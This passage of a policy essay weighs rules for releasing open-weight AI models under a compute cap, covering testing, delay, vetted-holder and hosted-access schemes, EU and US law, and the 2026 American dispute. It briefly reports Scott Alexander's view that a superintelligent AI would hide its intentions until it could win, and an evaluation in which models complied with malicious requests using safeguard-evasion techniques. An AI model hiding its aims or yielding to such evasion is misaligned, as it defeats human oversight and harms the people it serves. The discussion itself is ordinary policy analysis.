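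The same abilities help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how Google's Big Sleep agent, which looks for unknown flaws in software, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025. A similar tool could help criminals find flaws first. A fixed cap might gradually favor defenders, because if open models stopped improving, software makers could use them to find and repair most of the flaws those models can detect. This would work less well if organizations were slow to install updates or if attackers kept improving their models through post-training.

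Access to models helps defenders less against biological threats. Amodei argues that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while building defenses would take years even in the best case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that also finds that attackers have an advantage in biology and suggests that AI may increase that advantage. Spending on protection is still small. AISI's grants for protecting society from AI risks total up to £4 million, whereas private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

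A ban would also harm competition. In July 2026, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter opposing limits on American access to foreign open models. They warned that such limits would entrench incumbents, and cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the American government should instead support safer open models so that it does not leave the field to China.

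### Alexander's case for waiting

In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander took a neutral position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He worries about superintelligence and doubts that open weights can last, but he would not spend effort or political influence on banning them now. He argues that governments rarely act against a threat they have not experienced, then react strongly after the first serious harm, so campaigning for early action is worthwhile only when a response after that harm would come too late.

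Alexander puts an AI takeover in that category, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it could win. He leaves out hacking because he expects governments to act long before the internet stops working, though criminals might cause billions of dollars in damage first.

Biological attacks are the hardest case for Alexander's argument. He notes that the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and he expects AI to make such attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective. He reasons that an early attack with few victims would then prompt a ban. But he concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. Özcan and colleagues had reached a different conclusion a year earlier, warning that the absence of a catastrophe is not evidence of safety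 and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake.

Alexander also sees a positive reason to give open weights a chance, since they are the only way for people to own an AI model instead of using one on a company's terms. He thinks that difference could decide how much independence people keep if AI becomes central to the economy.

A cap would strengthen part of his case. By slowing progress, it would give governments more time to react between the first small harms and much larger ones. But a ban imposed after an attack could stop only new releases and large-scale hosting. The attackers' copies would still work, and under a fixed cap they might never become obsolete.

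## Release rules that try to serve both competition and safety

Governments that enforce a compute cap can choose rules between banning open release and allowing all of it. They could require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, or to wait a fixed period before publishing. They could also restrict the weights to approved organizations, or let the owner keep them private and sell access. The table compares these four rules with unrestricted release of any model below the cap.

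| Rule | Who decides | Evidence needed | How it can fail | Incumbents' remaining advantage | Control over use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free release below the cap | The developer | Records of training compute | A model under the cap proves dangerous | Stronger pre-cap models that stay private | None |
| Release after capability tests | A regulator or the developer | Tests of the model with its safeguards removed | Tests miss an ability, or the standard is impossible to meet | Models that fail, and the time testing takes | None once a model passes |
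| Release after a fixed delay | The legislature, which sets the period | Proof of when the model went on sale | The date arrives before anyone has dealt with a known danger | Sole use during the delay | Full during the delay, then none |
| Weights for vetted holders only | A regulator or the owner | Proof of each holder's security and purpose | One holder leaks the weights | A lead over everyone without approval | Partial, until a leak |
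| Hosted access without weights | The host, within any legal duties | Customers' identities and records of use | The host or a government cuts customers off | Control of prices, terms and customer data | High |

Free release and a testing rule both allow developers to publish model weights but don't require it, so an incumbent can still keep its best model private. It probably would if a fixed cap preserved its lead for years. These rules help with the fourth premise but not the third. A delay rule can help with both if the law sets a deadline for publishing the weights, not just the earliest permitted date.

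### Testing before release

Free release is the cheapest rule for a newcomer to follow and the easiest for a regulator to enforce, because the regulator needs to check only training compute. The MIRI draft comes close to this rule. But free release relies on the compute cap alone to keep dangerous models out of circulation, and compute is a poor predictor of a model's hacking or biology capabilities.

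DeepSeek has published a testing rule for its own models. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes the policy, dated December 2026, which has three levels:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights.
- **L2:** The model at least matches the strongest open-weight model but is below the global frontier. DeepSeek must analyze whether it crosses any safety red lines, reduce the risks and give explicit approval. Before publishing the weights, it must also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release.
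- **L3:** The model is at or above the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can show, and has recorded internally, an adequate margin of safety.

This is close to a marginal-risk test, since the requirements depend on what is already available. If the frontier were frozen, an open-weight developer that caught up with the incumbents would move from L2 to L3 just as its model became a full substitute for theirs, so the release that did most for competition would need the most evidence. DeepSeek also judges its own models, so if it withheld one, outsiders could not easily tell whether the reason was safety or commercial interest.

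Özcan and colleagues would give outside evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, a larger role. They found no commonly adopted release standard in mid-2025, so one company could release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta, for example, had released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

A shared test would remove that inconsistency, but small developers would find it hardest to afford. Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. Such an exemption would protect most newcomers, but not one whose model was capable enough to challenge an incumbent. A regulator could pay to test such models and set a deadline for its decision, so that a slow review did not become an indefinite ban.

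### A twelve-month delay

Suppose a law obliges developers to publish each model's weights 12 months after they begin selling it, and a fixed cap lasts ten years. If nothing else improves, then:

share of the period in which incumbents are alone = delay / length of the cap = 1/10

Newcomers would have the same model as the incumbents for the other nine years. If the frontier keeps moving, however, incumbents can replace each model before they have to publish it. The newest released model is then always a year behind:

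gap = delay in years × yearly improvement

At the recent rate of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the results are:

| Delay | Time alone under a ten-year fixed cap | Gap behind a moving frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 7 points |
| 12 months | 10% | 14 points |
| 24 months | 20% | 28 points |

In the first five months of 2026, the best open models were only about 8 points behind. Without a fixed cap, year-old models from incumbents would add little as long as other developers kept publishing their own models sooner. A delay could leave newcomers with older models if it also stopped those developers from publishing early. If a developer six months behind the frontier had to wait another 12 months to publish, newcomers would get a model 18 months behind, a gap of about 21 points.

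The fixed-cap result depends on the assumption that nothing else improves. Suppose an incumbent's post-training adds 5 points a year, and each improved version is released after its own 12-month delay. The released version would stay 5 points behind for as long as those gains continued, unless newcomers made up the difference with their own post-training.

The first year may also be worth more than a tenth of ten years' profits. With equal profits each year and a discount rate of 10 percent, it accounts for about 15 percent of their present value. During that year incumbents can also sign long contracts and build their model into customers' systems. If the cap lasted only two years, a 12-month delay would cover half of it. Under a treaty like Miotti's, where states review the limit every year, nobody would know in advance what fraction of the cap the delay would cover.

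A delay helps safety because people can learn from a year of supervised use. Software makers could use the closed model to fix flaws before criminals got the weights, though a year would help less against biological threats. But a fixed date forces release whatever the evidence shows, so the law would need a way to stop a dangerous release. Incumbents would then have a reason to ask for repeated extensions, which a regulator could limit by requiring new evidence each time.

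The closest existing proposal is in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Leading American developers have asked for an antitrust safe harbor, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against threats such as distillation. In return, the proposal would require them to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute concedes that few models may be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to existing firms' intellectual property.

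Under this exchange, newcomers would gain released models but might lose distillation, one of the methods that helps independent developers build their own models and keep up with the leaders. The exchange would help newcomers compete only if the scheduled models were good enough to replace what they lost.

### Vetted holders and hosted access

Approved organizations could receive weights that are too dangerous to publish. A hospital or software company could then adapt the model and keep its data private, while regulators would know who had copies. The difficulty is that one leak turns restricted access into open release. If each of n holders has an independent chance p of leaking the weights in a year, then over t years:

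chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If each of 20 holders has an illustrative 1 percent chance of leaking the weights each year, the chance of at least one leak is 18 percent in one year and 87 percent over ten. Cutting the number of holders to five reduces the ten-year figure to 39 percent, but leaves more newcomers without the model. Security would also have to hold for longer under a fixed cap, since leaked weights could stay near the frontier for the full ten years.

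Hosted access lets customers use a model without receiving its weights. Anthropic has used it to offer its Mythos model to selected partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar cybersecurity program called Daybreak. The companies chose the participants until July 2026, when the Trump administration began deciding who could use the latest models, according to a CNBC report republished in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

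Customers of a hosted model have to trust the host with their records. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* gives an example from January 2026, when a federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organizations suing the company. It also describes an argument by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that customers of closed models reveal business knowledge through their prompts and corrections, on top of the money they pay. A newcomer that uses an incumbent's model could therefore be helping the incumbent compete with it.

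A regulator could reduce this dependence by making the owner license its weights to several independent hosts for a set fee. The hosts would compete on price and service, and each would have to screen requests and block abusers. This would resemble AT&T's compulsory patent licensing in 1956, but with a limited number of licensees. Customers would not have their own copies, and a government could still shut down every host. But the incumbent would no longer control prices and customer data, and the arrangement would keep most of the control over how the model is used that open release gives up.

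### European and American law

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but not to get official approval before releasing them. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest that classification. If it stands, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model (including through simulated attacks), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

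The Act's exemption for open-source models is narrow. Under Article 53, a developer that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The licence must allow people to use, modify and distribute the model. A licence like Kimi K3's may not qualify because it requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement.

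The exemption also does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which is presumed when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above that threshold, while Kimi K2.5 is below it. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would keep all newly trained models from exceeding the threshold, but the European Commission could still classify one as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users.

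A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it emphasizes safeguards before release and clear warnings to companies that adapt the models, because developers can hardly monitor open models after release.

The United States has relied more on export controls, which have treated published weights more leniently than private ones. The Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion, issued in January 2025, controlled exports of advanced model weights, but only for closed models, as Just Security notes. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that this gave foreign developers a reason to publish their weights, since a model trained on American-controlled chips would be subject to the rules only if its weights were private. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

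In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on a hosted service, which led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order required an export licence to give any foreigner access, even inside the United States, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Lawfare calls this the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one. The department later reversed its decision.

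Hosted access therefore gave the government a great deal of control, but this hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. The government has much less control over published weights. The Jamestown Foundation says the United States has no legal tools to regulate them.

New regulatory tools might face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any system for licensing them. A testing rule would be safer from challenge if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal. These features would also protect newcomers from arbitrary refusals.

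### The American dispute of 2026

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) cites a report that the US Commerce Department discussed adding several Chinese open-weight developers to its Entity List in 2025, before Kimi K3 appeared. American companies would then have needed a licence to use their models. In July 2026, after K3's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could impose sanctions over distillation.

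On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many startups, argued that open weights create competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, avoid "premature restrictions," and treat ordinary distillation separately from unlawful copying.

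The letter accepts that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it calls for protections against "real and demonstrated harms." That standard works for harms that begin small but is weaker where the first serious harm could be a catastrophe. The record of prices and use supports the claims about competition better than it supports the claim that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety.

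OpenAI and Google signed within days. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier developer that refused. In a separate statement on July 27, Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition for at least some uses, but did not agree that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

In Anthropic's statement, Amodei also opposes banning American businesses from using open models. He argues that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and action against large-scale distillation. He says the tests would have to be global, including China, to be effective.

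Amodei's other two proposals, chip controls and action against distillation, could affect newcomers more than the tests would. Chinese developers supply most of the strongest open models, and Amodei says distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier. If these measures slowed those developers down, newcomers would get weaker models even though open release remained legal. Amodei defends the measures on national security grounds, and he could be right even if they reduce competition.

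The administration has mostly tried to discourage Chinese models without banning them. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported in July that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that none of the developers had been added to the Entity List over distillation.

However, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and services based on them. It signed the order on July 24, the date of the open letter, but did not make it public until October 19. The order did not affect purely commercial use, but a newcomer that built a product on DeepSeek could no longer sell it to those agencies.

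On August 4 the White House showed companies a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework covered closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities and left out American open-weight models, although a breakthrough in their abilities could bring them in later. Leaving out open-weight models spared small developers a burden, but these models are also the hardest to correct after release.

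A model's openness or origin is a poor substitute for examining the model itself. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 evaluation by CAISI in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests that used common techniques for evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. In the same evaluation, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. A developer's safety work matters, though someone who has the weights can still undo it.

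Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* says that in November the administration was considering a rule that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they used Chinese models. A House of Representatives report published that month also addressed American dependence on Chinese models. It found that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter in August, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Uren considers the report's account of the security risks vague but supports its recommendation that the United States build up its own open-weight industry.

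The Republican chairs of two House committees also urged the administration to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that a White House official restated the administration's "strong support" for open weights on November 24. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month, so the committees will have new chairs in January and their priorities may change.

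### Commercial motives as evidence

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Trump adviser David Sacks and others have charged that safety rules for open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes a rule to serve its own interests. The reported private lobbying by Anthropic and OpenAI adds to the suspicion.

A company's motive affects how much can be learned from its position. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

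new odds of danger = old odds × P(support for restriction if dangerous) / P(support for restriction if safe)

Suppose an incumbent would support restricting a model 90 percent of the time if it were dangerous, and 80 percent of the time if it were safe, because the restriction would remove a competitor either way. The incumbent's support would then raise an observer's estimate of the probability of danger only from 50 to 53 percent. This is weak evidence of danger, and it gives no reason to think the model is safe. Nvidia's opposition to restrictions is just as uninformative, because open models increase demand for its chips.

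Positions that go against a company's interests are more informative. If a developer of open models would support a restriction 50 percent of the time when a model was dangerous but only 5 percent when it was safe, its support would raise the probability of danger from the same 50 percent to 91 percent. DeepSeek's L3 rule may be an example, since DeepSeek built its reputation on open releases. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models and faces pressure from Beijing's draft export controls, so safety may not be its only reason for the rule.

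A restriction can both benefit incumbents and prevent real harm, so regulators have to judge the tests rather than the motives of whoever proposes them. They can also ask whether a less restrictive rule would give the same protection, and whether incumbents' own models must meet the same standard.

### Countries that depend on others' releases

Most countries have no frontier developer and little say in release rules made in Washington or Beijing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that some national projects rely on Chinese weights. Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's government helped fund, is based on DeepSeek-V3, and Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion model is based on Qwen.

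*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the think tank CNAS (2026), describes China's October draft as a potential shift away from its long support for open weights. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off releases, though it is not doing so now. She expects a cutoff to hurt startups and research institutions abroad more than China's own AI industry.

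Countries could keep using the copies they already have, but would lose access to new ones. With the frontier moving at 14 points a year, a national model that stopped getting new weights would soon fall far behind. Under a fixed cap, a country's existing copy would keep its value for much longer, so the last release before the rules changed might be the most important one for that country.

Vetted holding and hosted access would leave these countries more exposed, because a foreign government could refuse or withdraw approval. The June 2026 directive did this to customers of an American company. A testing rule with international evaluators would give these countries some influence over the decision, and a binding release date would let them plan. Under the MIRI draft, however, a country that wanted to replace a foreign model with its own large model would need approval from both American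 and Chinese inspectors.
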